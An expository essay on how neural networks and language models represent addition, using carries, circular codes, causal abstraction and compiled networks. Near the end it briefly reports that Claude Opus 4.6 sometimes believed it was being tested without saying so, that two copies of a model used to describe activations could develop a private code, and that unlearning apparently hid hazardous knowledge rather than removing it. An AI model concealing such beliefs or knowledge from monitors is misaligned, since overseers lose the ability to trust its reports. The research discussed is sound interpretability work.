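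The model often gets questions wrong when the sum goes well past December, such as the one about twenty months after October. But when the researchers copied its state from questions it had got wrong, the correct sum (30 for the October question) came out 63% of the time. This suggests that the model had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month. Here content explains failure quite precisely, as Shea thinks it should, because it distinguishes faulty addition from faulty conversion when both lead to the same kind of wrong answer.

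Much of the adding happens in 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Setting them to zero reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When the model is asked what time it will be four hours after 18:00, the neurons in each group together represent the position of 22 on a circle with that group's period. Switching off the two neurons with a period of 2 made the model more likely to be off by one, giving an odd number instead of an even one or the reverse.

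Feucht and colleagues could also steer the model to a different sum by changing its position on the circles. They had to make the signal ten times its normal strength, so other parts of the model probably affect the answer too.

A small network that uses circles to add modulo 12 would represent 14 and 2 as the same point. Llama has different states for 14 and 2 in this layer, although both lead to February. Two networks could therefore give the same answers to every question about months, even if only one of them had a state for the number 14.

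### Errors at the carry

A model's mistakes can provide evidence about its method even when researchers can see only its answers. Bie and colleagues asked several language models, most of them from 2025, to add pairs of numbers up to 100 digits long and write only the answer. Almost all of the models did much worse as the numbers got longer. The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. It usually wrote a short program, so a conventional adder computed the sum.

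Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of the errors made by Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% of those made by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% of those made by GPT-5. In one, the model lined the numbers up wrongly, for example by treating 555555 + 123456 as 5555550 + 123456. In the other, it carried from a column that added up to 9, or failed to carry from a column that added up to 10. GPT-5 did better when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, probably because it receives digits in groups of three.

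In a working chip, a column either produces a carry or doesn't, so there are no such near misses. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, explain why a language model might have them. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small language model, 10,000 problems that each involved adding three ten-digit numbers. The model writes its answer from left to right, so it needs each carry before it has written the digits that produce it. They propose that it estimates a "carry potential".

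In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the ones to 11, so the carry potential for the hundreds digit is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51. Rounding this down gives the correct carry of 1, so the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6. If the potential were 0.98, a slight overestimate would produce a carry that shouldn't be there.

The model's errors fitted this proposal fairly well. They were most common when the potential was close to a whole number and rarest when it was about halfway between two. A curve that assumes random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 accounted for 80% of the variation in the error rate. On that curve, the model errs about a third of the time when the potential is 0.98 and almost never when it is 1.51.

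Wen and colleagues also pushed the model's final-layer state along the direction that separates a carry of 1 from a carry of 2, which could change the digit from 4 to 5 or back. States already near the boundary needed a smaller push. This is good evidence that the model uses something like the potential, although it doesn't show how earlier layers compute it.

Voltages in a chip are continuous too, and gates also treat them as high or low according to a threshold. But a slightly weak voltage on a carry wire is unrelated to the size of the sum, and the next gate normally restores it. In Qwen3-4B, by contrast, the difference between 0.1 and 0.9 corresponds to how close the remaining columns are to producing a carry.

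Multiplication errors look different. Bolton and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-2B on products of small numbers and found that Wen's noise curve fitted its errors worse than a flat line did. When the model got the tens digit wrong, its answer still had the correct parity (odd or even) in that digit 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% for random mistakes. That would make sense if the model stored a digit's parity separately from the digit itself. But the effect was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent from the Llama and Gemma models they tested, and they haven't yet tried changing the relevant states.

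### Counterparts in a conventional adder

Some of these states correspond closely to parts of a conventional calculator. A circle with two positions shows whether the sum is odd, as does the rightmost output wire of a binary adder. A circle with ten positions corresponds exactly to the last digit in a calculator that stores each decimal digit separately, though no single wire in a binary chip matches it. The whole-number part of Wen's carry potential is an ordinary carry. Exoo's network fetches the value of a variable and then adds it, as compiled code does. Llama's 14 matches the intermediate result in a program that computes `6 + 8` and then takes the remainder after dividing by 12.

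A ripple-carry adder has no counterpart to other states found in these networks, such as the fractional part of the carry potential, the midpoint of two numbers on a circle, or a separate estimate of the answer's rough size. When the adder computes 3 + 5, none of its wires shows a trace of 3 + 3. Each carry in the adder has its own wire, whereas a single hidden unit in He's network makes only an imprecise contribution to the score of every possible answer, which is roughly the arrangement Chalmers called subsymbolic.

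A conventional program could also have most of these states, if researchers have interpreted them correctly. A programmer could store the cosines and sines for the numbers 0 to 6 in a table, combine them with the two identities and choose the answer with the highest score. The program would have variables for the same angles as the clock and would have no carry.

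## Whether one reading of a network's insides can be shown to be right

A programmer who writes a variable for an angle or a carry can say what it is for. A researcher's claim that some state of a trained network is an angle or a carry is a hypothesis. Several views about content, including Cummins's and Shea's, depend on whether such hypotheses are true.

### Probes

To test whether a state represents the carry, a researcher can run the network on many sums, record the state each time, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the carry from these recordings. If the probe also succeeds on sums it wasn't trained on, the state contains information about the carry.

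In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding argues that explaining a network's behaviour by what it represents requires more than this. Suppose a language model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and someone suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. Harding proposes three criteria for assessing such claims:

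- *Information*: the pattern of activations bears information about the property, such as being a verb.
- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property for some input.

She offers these as building blocks that people with different theories of content can adapt, and not as a definition.

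Harding measures the information a state *h* carries about a property *Z* as H(*Z*) − H(*Z* | *h*), the uncertainty about the property before the state is known minus the uncertainty that remains afterward. In a half-adder, only one of the four possible input pairs produces a carry, so if the pairs are equally likely, the uncertainty about the carry is 0.81 bits. In the counting network, knowing *q* removes all of it. In the difference network, knowing *u* removes 0.12 bits, because there is never a carry when *u* is 1.

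The unit *w* in the difference network removes all 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the carry, since it is 2 when there is a carry and 0 or 1 when there isn't. A probe could therefore read the carry from *w* without error. But the network itself computes the carry from all three of its hidden units, as (*w* − *u* − *v*)/2.

### Changing a state

Harding's test for use is to reduce the information the state carries about the property, leave the state otherwise unchanged, and see whether the system performs its task worse.

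Removing information from a network's activations is difficult because nobody knows in advance how the later layers use it. Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. An intervention counts as removing the information only if it makes every plausible probe less certain, and she suggests that plausible probes should be linear and no larger than necessary. It is also hard to remove one kind of information without affecting another. To fill the gap in "The man with the children … at us", a model may need information about which nouns are singular and which noun goes with the verb. If the same activations carry both, trying to remove one may damage the other, and the answer may get worse because of that damage.

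Researchers often use a more specific test, the interchange intervention, in which they replace a state with the value it has for a different input. Feucht and colleagues, for example, copied states from questions about months into ordinary sums.

We can test whether *w* represents the carry by replacing its value in one sum with its value from another. For 1 + 1, the difference network has *w* = 2 and gives a digit of 0 and a carry of 1. If we replace *w* with its value for 0 + 0, which is 0, the carry changes to 0 and the digit stays the same, as it should if *w* represents the carry. But 0 + 1 doesn't produce a carry either, and its value of *w* is 1. Copying that value into 1 + 1 gives a carry of (1 − 0 − 0)/2, or one half, instead of 0. So *w* does not represent the carry, even though the probe was perfect and one of the two interventions gave the expected result.

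Some philosophers doubt that the third criterion is needed. Harding includes it because people want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) replies that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own, so a test for whether a state is a representation needn't include the possibility of error. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the criterion redundant for its own purposes. Its standards already require a model's beliefs to be largely accurate, and they test whether the model uses those beliefs by checking whether its answers get worse as the beliefs become less accurate.

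### Matching a whole algorithm

A claim that a state represents the carry is usually part of a larger claim about the steps a network goes through. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes how to test those steps together. It treats both the network and the proposed algorithm as causal models, which are lists of variables, each with a rule that sets its value from the values of others. The simplest intervention on a causal model replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value.

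The algorithm *H* is a causal abstraction of the network *L* if there are two fixed translations, τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm and ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm, such that

τ(Run(*L* with *i*)) = Run(*H* with ω(*i*))

for every intervention *i* that ω covers. We can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention and run the algorithm, and the outcome has to be the same. This is like Cummins's Tower Bridge, except that both routes now include changes to the intermediate steps.

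Their example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or both contain different ones. A circuit of three XNOR gates can do this for inputs of 0 and 1. The first gate sets *B*₁ to 1 if the first two inputs match, the second sets *B*₂ to 1 if the other two match, and the third sets the answer *C* to 1 if *B*₁ and *B*₂ are equal.

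Geiger and colleagues then give a small network with four inputs and two hidden layers. The units in its first hidden layer are

ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₄) and ReLU(*x*₄ − *x*₃).

If the first two inputs match, the first two units are both 0. Otherwise one of them is 1. Let *d*₁ be the sum of these two units and *d*₂ the sum of the other two. Each sum is 0 if its pair of inputs matches and 1 if the pair differs. The second hidden layer contains ReLU(*d*₁ − *d*₂), ReLU(*d*₂ − *d*₁), *d*₁ and *d*₂. The output unit adds these with weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, then applies a ReLU.

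| First pair | Second pair | Second hidden layer | Total | Output | Are the pairs alike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| match | differ | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| differ | match | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| differ | differ | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1.98 | 0 | yes |

The last two weights can't be positive. At +0.99, two pairs that both differ would give a total of 1.98, and the network would wrongly answer no. For inputs of 0 and 1, weights of zero would also work, but the negative weights let the network compare other numbers. For the pairs 5, 2 and 4, 3, *d*₁ is 3 and *d*₂ is 1, so the total is 2 − 3.96 = −1.96. The output is 0, which is correct because both pairs differ.

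In the translation, *B*₁ is 1 when the first two hidden units are equal, *B*₂ is 1 when the next two are equal, and *C* is 1 when the output is 0. Nothing in the circuit corresponds to the second hidden layer. One test of the translation starts with the input 1, 1, 1, 0. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is no. Replacing the first two hidden units with the values they have when the first pair is 1, 0 makes both *d*₁ and *d*₂ equal to 1 and changes the answer to yes. Changing *B*₁ from 1 to 0 in the circuit also changes the answer to yes.

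The translation applies only to values that the units take when the network runs on its intended inputs. If someone forced both of the first two units to 3 while the second pair matched, the units in each pair would be equal, but the output would be 0.06 and the answer would be no.

Geiger and colleagues suggest that when an algorithm fits a network in this way, the network's states take on the contents of the corresponding variables. The first two hidden units would together represent whether the first pair matches. This assumes that the inputs and outputs already have contents, so the method can't determine whether a chip computes *a* + *b* or *a* + *b* + 1.

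### Which translations to allow

In that network, each variable of the circuit has its own group of hidden units. Trained networks usually separate variables less clearly. When Geiger and others trained a network on the pairs task, they could not find separate groups of units for *B*₁ and *B*₂. They found the two variables after rotating the axes of a hidden layer, so that each new axis was a weighted sum of the old units. An alignment map is a function that translates a network's activations into an algorithm's variables, and a rotation is a linear alignment map.

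Allowing linear maps can change what we conclude about a network. No single unit in the difference half-adder equals the carry, but we can describe its hidden layer without losing any information by using the quantities *w*, (*w* − *u* − *v*)/2 and *u* − *v*. For all four sums, *w* equals *p* in the counting network, and (*w* − *u* − *v*)/2 equals *q*.

The interventions match as well. If we copy *q* from 1 + 1 into 0 + 1 in the counting network, *p* stays at 1 and *q* becomes 1, so the digit is −1 and the carry is 1. To do the same in the difference network, we set (*w* − *u* − *v*)/2 to 1 and leave the other two quantities alone. That makes *u* = −1, *v* = 0 and *w* = 1, and the network also gives a digit of −1 and a carry of 1. So the difference network implements the counting algorithm, and has a state for the carry, if we allow linear maps, but not if each variable must have its own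 units. The intervention gives *u* a negative value, which a ReLU unit can never produce, so someone might suspect that the match is artificial.

The reverse translation is impossible. The counting network has the same hidden values for 0 + 1 and 1 + 0, but the pair (*u*, *v*) differs between these sums, so no function of the counting network's hidden values can recover it.

Allowing only linear maps may also be too strict. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks store each symbol as a direction and its place in the sequence as an order of magnitude, and no linear map can separate the places. They add that nobody has yet found a variable in a large pretrained language model that requires a non-linear map. A linear map is enough for the circular codes for numbers, although each code needs two coordinates.

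### Stones that run programs

Philosophers were arguing about loose translations between physical states and program states long before anyone trained these networks. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that, on a simple view of what running a program means, ordinary objects run every program. John Searle made a version of the same argument when he said that, on such a view, his wall was running WordStar.

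On the simple view, an object runs a program if its states can be paired with the program's states so that they occur in the right order. Suppose a chip passes through four states as it adds 2 and 3, while a stone warming in the sun passes through four temperatures. Someone can pair the temperatures with the chip's states in order, and by that standard the stone has also added 2 and 3. Someone could equally pair the same temperatures with four states of a chess program, and the stone would then count as having played a chess move.

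The pairing covers only what actually happened, not what the stone would have done if the numbers had been 2 and 4. Chalmers replied by requiring more structure. He divided each state of a computation into parts, like the separate wires of a chip, and required that each part correspond to a part of the object. The causal relations between the object's parts must also match the program's rules, including the rules for states that don't occur in a given run. A stone has no part that would change if two other parts were both "on", so nothing in it corresponds to the carry.

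Causal abstraction develops this reply by using interventions to test what would happen in other circumstances. The reply works well for stones, but a neural network's many parts and intricate causal relations can support far more translations than a stone's can.

### Any network, any algorithm

Earlier in 2025, Méloux and colleagues had shown that several algorithms can fit the same neural network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, went much further. They proved that if alignment maps can be any invertible functions, then any algorithm for a task fits any network that meets these conditions:

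- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No layer has the same state for two different inputs.
- For every layer and every possible answer, some state of the layer leads to that answer.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Most of these conditions are easy to meet, at least approximately. If every input produces a different state, the state contains everything about the input, and a complicated enough function can calculate any intermediate result from it. If each answer can be produced by at least one state, the function can also ensure that the network gives the answer the algorithm requires after an intervention. In the counting half-adder, different inputs don't always produce different states, so the difference algorithm doesn't fit it.

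This result is stronger than Putnam's because its translations pass interchange interventions. Someone could use such a translation to describe an adder that stores all its answers as working out carries from right to left, and nobody could refute that description by swapping the values of the supposed carries.

Sutter and colleagues also looked for such maps in practice. They trained each map so that the network's answers after an intervention would agree with the algorithm's, then measured how often the two agreed on new interventions. In a small network trained on the pairs task, linear maps worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, while non-linear maps worked almost perfectly in every layer. Non-linear maps also achieved more than 80% agreement in an untrained network with random weights.

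The results for language models were more striking. The researchers used models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million weights, and sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody. The model has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm stores the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose a name. With non-linear maps, the algorithm fitted untrained models of every size with 100% accuracy, even though those models couldn't do the task at all.

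A random language model does not implement this algorithm. The alignment map was powerful enough to supply whatever the model lacked. Researchers had faced the same problem with probes, because a powerful probe can learn to compute a property that the network itself never computes. They never agreed on how to trade a probe's accuracy against its complexity, and Sutter and colleagues think there is no principled way to do so for alignment maps either.

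Even so, trained and untrained models differed in the experiments. The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers worked nearly perfectly throughout training. Maps with one or two layers worked perfectly only later in training, and a linear map came close only when training was complete. So we learn more about a model from how complex a map it needs than from the fact that some map works.

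A powerful map can also fail to find a match that seems to exist. For the pairs task, Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer. Agreement stayed near 50% even with non-linear maps, although further experiments suggested that the hidden layers still contained the object's identity. They concluded that the maps were probably too small to find it.

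### Readings that predict something new

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They also accept that, by their own definition, a network implements every algorithm that some translation fits, but they deny that each of these algorithms explains what the network does.

They illustrate the difference with another circuit for the pairs task. One part compares the first pair, and another computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step. No part compares only the second pair, but if we define *B*₂ as 1 when the two parts agree, the circuit fits the original three-gate algorithm. This translation gives perfect control over the circuit but requires some odd interventions. To make *B*₁ equal 1, for example, we have to fix the first part at 1 and also rewire the other part so that it uses only the second pair. Many people would say that this circuit doesn't really compare the second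 pair.

Geiger and colleagues doubt that we could ask for more than such a translation if we only wanted to explain one device's answers to a fixed set of inputs. But people usually want to know how a system will respond to inputs nobody has tried, or after further training. Suppose a child succeeds at the pairs task with shapes and faces. If the child does this by comparing the items within each pair and then comparing the results, the child should also succeed with arrows, provided they can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child fails, the inner state that tracked matching faces didn't represent sameness in general.

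They cite supporting work on language models by Huang and colleagues, who located variables with linear maps and used them to predict how models would do on altered versions of a task. One task was to say whether a price lies between two numbers, and an altered version might give the price in Turkish lira instead of dollars. A map tailored to one set of inputs is unlikely to help with such predictions. Sutter and colleagues themselves describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting.

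The two half-adders show how a new input can settle a dispute between readings of a network. On the four normal sums, the counting algorithm fits the difference network through a linear map. Giving both networks the inputs 2 and 0 provides a further test.

| | Hidden values | Digit | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting network | *p* = 2, *q* = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Difference network | *u* = 2, *v* = 0, *w* = 2 | 2 | 0 |

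The counting algorithm predicts a carry, but the difference network doesn't produce one. The network's own formulas predict its answer correctly. This is a good reason to say the difference network subtracts its inputs from each other rather than counting them, even though both descriptions were equally accurate for every sum the networks were built to do.

Testing a reading's predictions on new inputs can show which steps a device goes through, but not what those steps represent. A reading that swaps an adder's 0 and 1 labels, or treats the adder as a multiplier, fits new inputs as well as it fit the old ones.

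The reply also affects what counts as an error. For the network that learned from a misprint that 4 + 5 is 8, an algorithm that adds every pair except 4 and 5 fits perfectly, while ordinary addition fits with one exception. Geiger and colleagues say of a similar case that the network strictly implements the algorithm with the exception built in. We can say that one of the network's states misrepresents the sum only if we prefer the simpler but less accurate algorithm. They suggest that we might prefer it because simple algorithms tend to predict better, or because the larger system treats the odd answer as a mistake and tends to correct it. Harding's third criterion depends on this choice, which is the same as the one between plus and quus.

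### A chip without its documentation

The same difficulties arise with conventional hardware. An engineer could build Geiger and colleagues' disputed circuit from ordinary logic gates. In 2017, the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested their field's methods on a simulated microprocessor running video games. They chose a chip because people already understand it completely, so they could check whether the methods explained it correctly.

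One method was to disable the chip's transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of the brain. Some transistors were necessary for only one of the games. They did simple jobs, such as forming part of an adder, that only that game happened to rely on. Someone who knew nothing about chips might conclude from the same results that these transistors represented something in the game, such as the ape in *Donkey Kong*.

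The intervention was sound and showed that the game needed those transistors, but it didn't show what they were for. To find that out, researchers would have to study how each transistor responds to its inputs and what the rest of the circuit does with its output, then test their explanation with other programs. They have to do the same with hidden units.

Engineers rarely face this problem with a chip, because they have its documentation and can easily check it. Anyone with a probe and a power supply can force a carry wire high or low and see whether the next column changes as expected, so the simplest possible alignment map works. For a trained network, researchers have to find the map as well as the algorithm, and the map they find could itself be performing the computation they attribute to the network.

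### How far researchers have got

For small networks that only add, researchers can often check a proposed algorithm against every weight and every input. This is much harder for large language models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how they interact. This has proved difficult to do completely, and over the past year the team has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar move at Google DeepMind away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models.

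Lindsey reports more success translating a model's internal states into text. Anthropic now bases some of its monitoring on tools that do this, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, which starts with two copies of a language model. One copy learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

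If the reconstruction is good, the description must contain information about the activation. But that information might not be in the plain meaning of the words, because the two copies could learn to use some phrases as a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. They found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their case studies with independent methods. In one case, the descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

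Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a simpler tool that reads concepts from a model's intermediate layers through a single linear map for each layer. Their new version is better than the old one at finding the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning, partly because it discards noisy data and filters out spurious words. Since the tool needs this filter, it can evidently produce wrong readings.

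Cammarata claims that single neurons are mostly understandable. If he is right, researchers could do without elaborate maps, which would make it easier to show that a reading is right. He argues that one early image classifier misled the field. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense to the people who first studied it, but 99% to 100% of the last-layer neurons are easy to interpret in a version with ordinary design improvements and the same size and training data.

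Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether readings of single neurons are good enough to use. They picked neurons by what activates them and what they add to the model's output. These neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that others had trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity. The models did badly on tests of those facts, but in most cases the training seemed to have hidden the knowledge without removing it.

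## What would change if a calculator turned out to be a neural network

Suppose a shopkeeper opens the calculator she has relied on for ten years and finds a chip running a small neural network where she expected an adding circuit. The discovery by itself supports the conclusion that she knew less than she thought about how the calculator works, but not that it was never really adding or that its display never meant what she took it to mean.

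### What the discovery changes

A user who has seen a ripple-carry circuit answer a few thousand varied sums correctly has good reason to trust it with the next one, because similar gates handle every column and a faulty gate would probably have spoiled many of those answers. The same test gives her less assurance about a neural network, which may have memorised sums like the ones she tried, or may go wrong when a column adds up to 9 or 10, as some language models do. If she has told her staff that the machine carries the 1, she may also have to withdraw that explanation, because the network may never have performed that step.

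But opening the case doesn't change how the calculator worked last year, who made it or how people used it. On most views of content, facts like these determine what the display was about. If "5" stood for five on a bill in March, that is still true in April. And if no state inside the calculator was ever about a carry, her belief that one was didn't make it so.

Views that make content depend on interpretation may be an exception. If the display is about numbers because people read it that way, the shopkeeper's ten years of reading it helped give it that content, and the discovery doesn't undo them. Inner states are harder to explain this way, because if they were about whatever people currently take them to be about, a repair manual that labelled one of the network's units "carry" could never be wrong. More plausibly, a state is about whatever the best interpretation of the device would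 assign to it, even if nobody has worked that interpretation out. In that case, the shopkeeper has learned something about the calculator without changing what it represents.

So her complaint that the calculator never really added needs some other support. The calculator she owned would have to differ in content from the one she thought she owned.

### Four calculators with the same answers

Imagine four calculators with the same keys and display. Each adds two whole numbers from 0 to 15 and gets all 256 sums right.

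- The conventional adder is a chip with a ripple-carry circuit.
- The compiled network is a neural network whose weights a compiler worked out from the adder's program.
- The trained network learned from example sums and adds by a different method.
- The stored table holds all 256 answers and looks them up.

When someone enters 2 + 3, all four devices display 5. People read all four displays the same way, and any interpretation that makes one device an adder makes the others adders too. All four also have the function of giving sums, whether from design or training. So on the main views, all four displays have the same content, though for different reasons. (Dretske would say none of the four adds.) Any difference in content must be in the devices' inner states.

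### Compiling a program into a network

A program can be compiled into a neural network. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that produces transformer weights from programs written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Some operations work on each position in the input separately, as a transformer's hidden layers do, and others move information between positions, as attention does.

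One of their programs reads a string of letters and computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are x. Its variable `is_x` is 1 where the letter is x and 0 elsewhere. Its variable `frac_prevs` is the average of `is_x` over the current position and all earlier ones.

| Input | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

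The compiler works out which steps depend on which, and what values each variable can take. It turns the step for `is_x` into a hidden layer and the step for `frac_prevs` into attention, and puts them in order. A transformer passes a list of numbers from layer to layer for each position, and the compiler reserves a separate place in that list for each variable. Here the list has 14 numbers, of which twelve hold the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds `frac_prevs`. The compiler then sets the weights so that each layer reads from and writes to the right places.

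With the compiler's notes, anyone could find each variable in this network. If someone compiled an adder this way, the number in the place for `carry` would be 1 exactly when the program's `carry` was 1, and changing that number would change the answer just as changing `carry` would in the program. Networks like this best support Fodor and Pylyshyn's reply that a network may merely implement symbols.

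Conventional arithmetic can also be built into an ordinary language model. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) compiled circuits for addition, subtraction and multiplication into two existing models without any training. The models got 99.17% and 100% of six-digit problems right, compared with 42.2% and 61.7% when they were instead fine-tuned on 12,800 examples. The circuits determine when to carry by comparing totals with thresholds halfway between whole numbers, such as 9.5, so small rounding errors usually don't change the answer. When the circuits ran at higher numerical precision, both models scored 100%. The models presumably still contain whatever method of adding they had learned from text, so what their states represent during a sum would depend on which method they were using.

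Other networks can run many different programs. According to *Loom* (2026), Tzamos built an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level programming language, into a seven-layer transformer. The network takes a program as input and runs it step by step. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists two projects that compiled a processor into the language model Qwen3.5-4B. A network can also learn to be an interpreter. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) describes a transformer trained on records of randomly generated programs in a small language. It then ran unseen programs written by people, with 100% of its output tokens correct.

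If someone ran `total = a + b` on such a network, the calculator would be a conventional program running on a neural network, which would run on an ordinary chip. Whether it counted as a program or a network would depend on the level being described. On views where `total` has content when a laptop runs the program, it is hard to see why it would lose that content here.

The shopkeeper couldn't always tell a compiled network from a trained one by looking at its weights. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a method that converts compiled transformers into ones whose weights have the same distribution as those of trained networks. *LM2* compiles an already trained network into another model, so a component can be both trained and compiled.

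A little training can change how a compiled network stores its variables. Lindner and colleagues compiled a program that sorts numbers, then trained a compressed version of the network to do the same job. The compressed version was almost perfectly accurate, but it seemed to store the position each number should move to as a single quantity, whereas the original had a separate place for each possible position. If they are right, training changed the vehicle of the representation without changing its content.

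### Training a network that uses another method

Suppose the trained network adds on a circle with 31 steps. The sum of two numbers from 0 to 15 is at most 30, so addition modulo 31 always gives the ordinary answer. Like other networks that add angles, this network never carries.

On Cummins's view, the network's inner states differ in content from the chip's. One of the network's states represents the whole sum as a position on a circle, while the chip has a state for each carry. Shea can say much the same, since training kept the circular states because they helped produce right answers. If content must come from what someone intended, the states have none, unless the purpose of the whole device extends to them. Chalmers could say that the network's patterns have content of their own, provided no symbolic program describes the network exactly.

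But a conventional program could add angles too, and on Cummins's view its variables would have the same contents as the network's states. So on this view the chip and the trained network differ because they use different methods, not because one is a network.

### Storing all the answers

The stored table resembles, on a small scale, a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block asked whether two systems could behave alike in all actual and possible situations and still differ in the processing behind their behaviour. In his example, programmers write down every sensible conversation that would fit into an hour. The machine finds one that begins with everything said so far and replies with the next line. It answers as an intelligent person would, but Block denied that it was intelligent. He concluded that intelligence depends on the kind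 of processing that produces the behaviour.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. A similar reply would be hard to make about the four calculators, because they give the same answer to every sum anyone can enter.

Nobody could build Block's machine, because there are far too many conversations to store, but a table for the four-bit calculator is easy to build. Its 256 answers take five bits each, or 160 bytes in total. For eight-digit numbers, a table of sums alone would hold 10¹⁶ answers and take up about 35 million gigabytes. So if the shopkeeper's calculator handles eight digits, she can be sure it doesn't store every answer.

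Block's argument is about intelligence, and the table calculator's display could be about numbers even if the device has none. Still, the example helps with the shopkeeper's complaint. In a later essay, Block notes that descriptions of behaviour often contain assumptions about its causes. The same movements might be throwing, or a dance to get ants off, depending on the mental state behind them. "Adding" is ambiguous in a similar way. It can mean giving the right sums, which all four calculators do, or working them out, which the table doesn't do. Whoever worked out its entries beforehand may have carried, but nothing in the table represents those carries. If the shopkeeper means that her calculator never worked anything out, she needs to know which method it uses, and learning that it is a network doesn't tell her.

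A neural network can be a stored table. The compiler Tracr turns some operations into hidden layers that look up their results. If a programmer writes the addition of two symbols as a single operation, the compiled network will look up the answer, but if the program adds column by column, the network will carry digits between columns.

The next table gives the verdicts on what each state is about, taking Cummins, Chalmers and Shea as examples of the last three views.

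| What gives states their content | "5" on any of the displays | Carry wire in the conventional adder | `carry` in the compiled network | Final position on the circle in the trained network | Entry for 2 + 3 in the stored table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makers and users | Five, because people read it that way | The carry, as the designer intended | The carry, as the programmer intended | Nothing, or only a share in the device's purpose | Five, as whoever filled in the table intended |
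| Adding (Cummins) | Five, because the displays fit addition | The carry | The carry | The sum | Five, with no steps before it |
| Internal organisation (Chalmers) | Not settled by organisation alone | The carry, with borrowed content | The carry, with borrowed content | The sum, perhaps with original content | Five, with borrowed content |
| Design, training and use (Shea) | Five, by design or training | The carry, because it helps explain right answers | The carry, for the same reason | The sum, because training kept this state for its role in right answers | Five, by design |

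In every row, the carry has the same content in the conventional adder and the compiled network. The entries for the trained network are less certain, because they assume we know the network's method and because Chalmers's verdict depends on whether the network has an exact symbolic description.

### Recovering a program from a network

One way researchers have tried to extract programs from trained networks is to restrict the networks so that they are easy to convert. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained transformers in which each part reads only certain variables and writes its result to its own place, as in a compiled network. Training starts by letting each part mix several variables and gradually narrows the mix to one, until every part follows a fixed rule that converts directly into Python code.

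The resulting programs got more than 99% of test answers right on five of seven tasks, such as reversing a string or sorting, though ordinary transformers did better on most of the tasks. But one sorting program was about 300 lines long and relied on rules of thumb. For example, one part looked for a 1 when choosing an early item in the sorted list and for a 4 when choosing a later one.

Addition is harder for these restricted networks. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained them on sums of one- and two-digit numbers. The best early version got 2.73% of complete answers right. Better training examples and other changes raised this to 76.30%, but the network still got a sum of two one-digit numbers wrong. In one run, a network that could still mix its variables got 90.50% of sums right, while the program extracted from it at that moment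 got 14.16%, so the program was a poor guide to how the network was adding.

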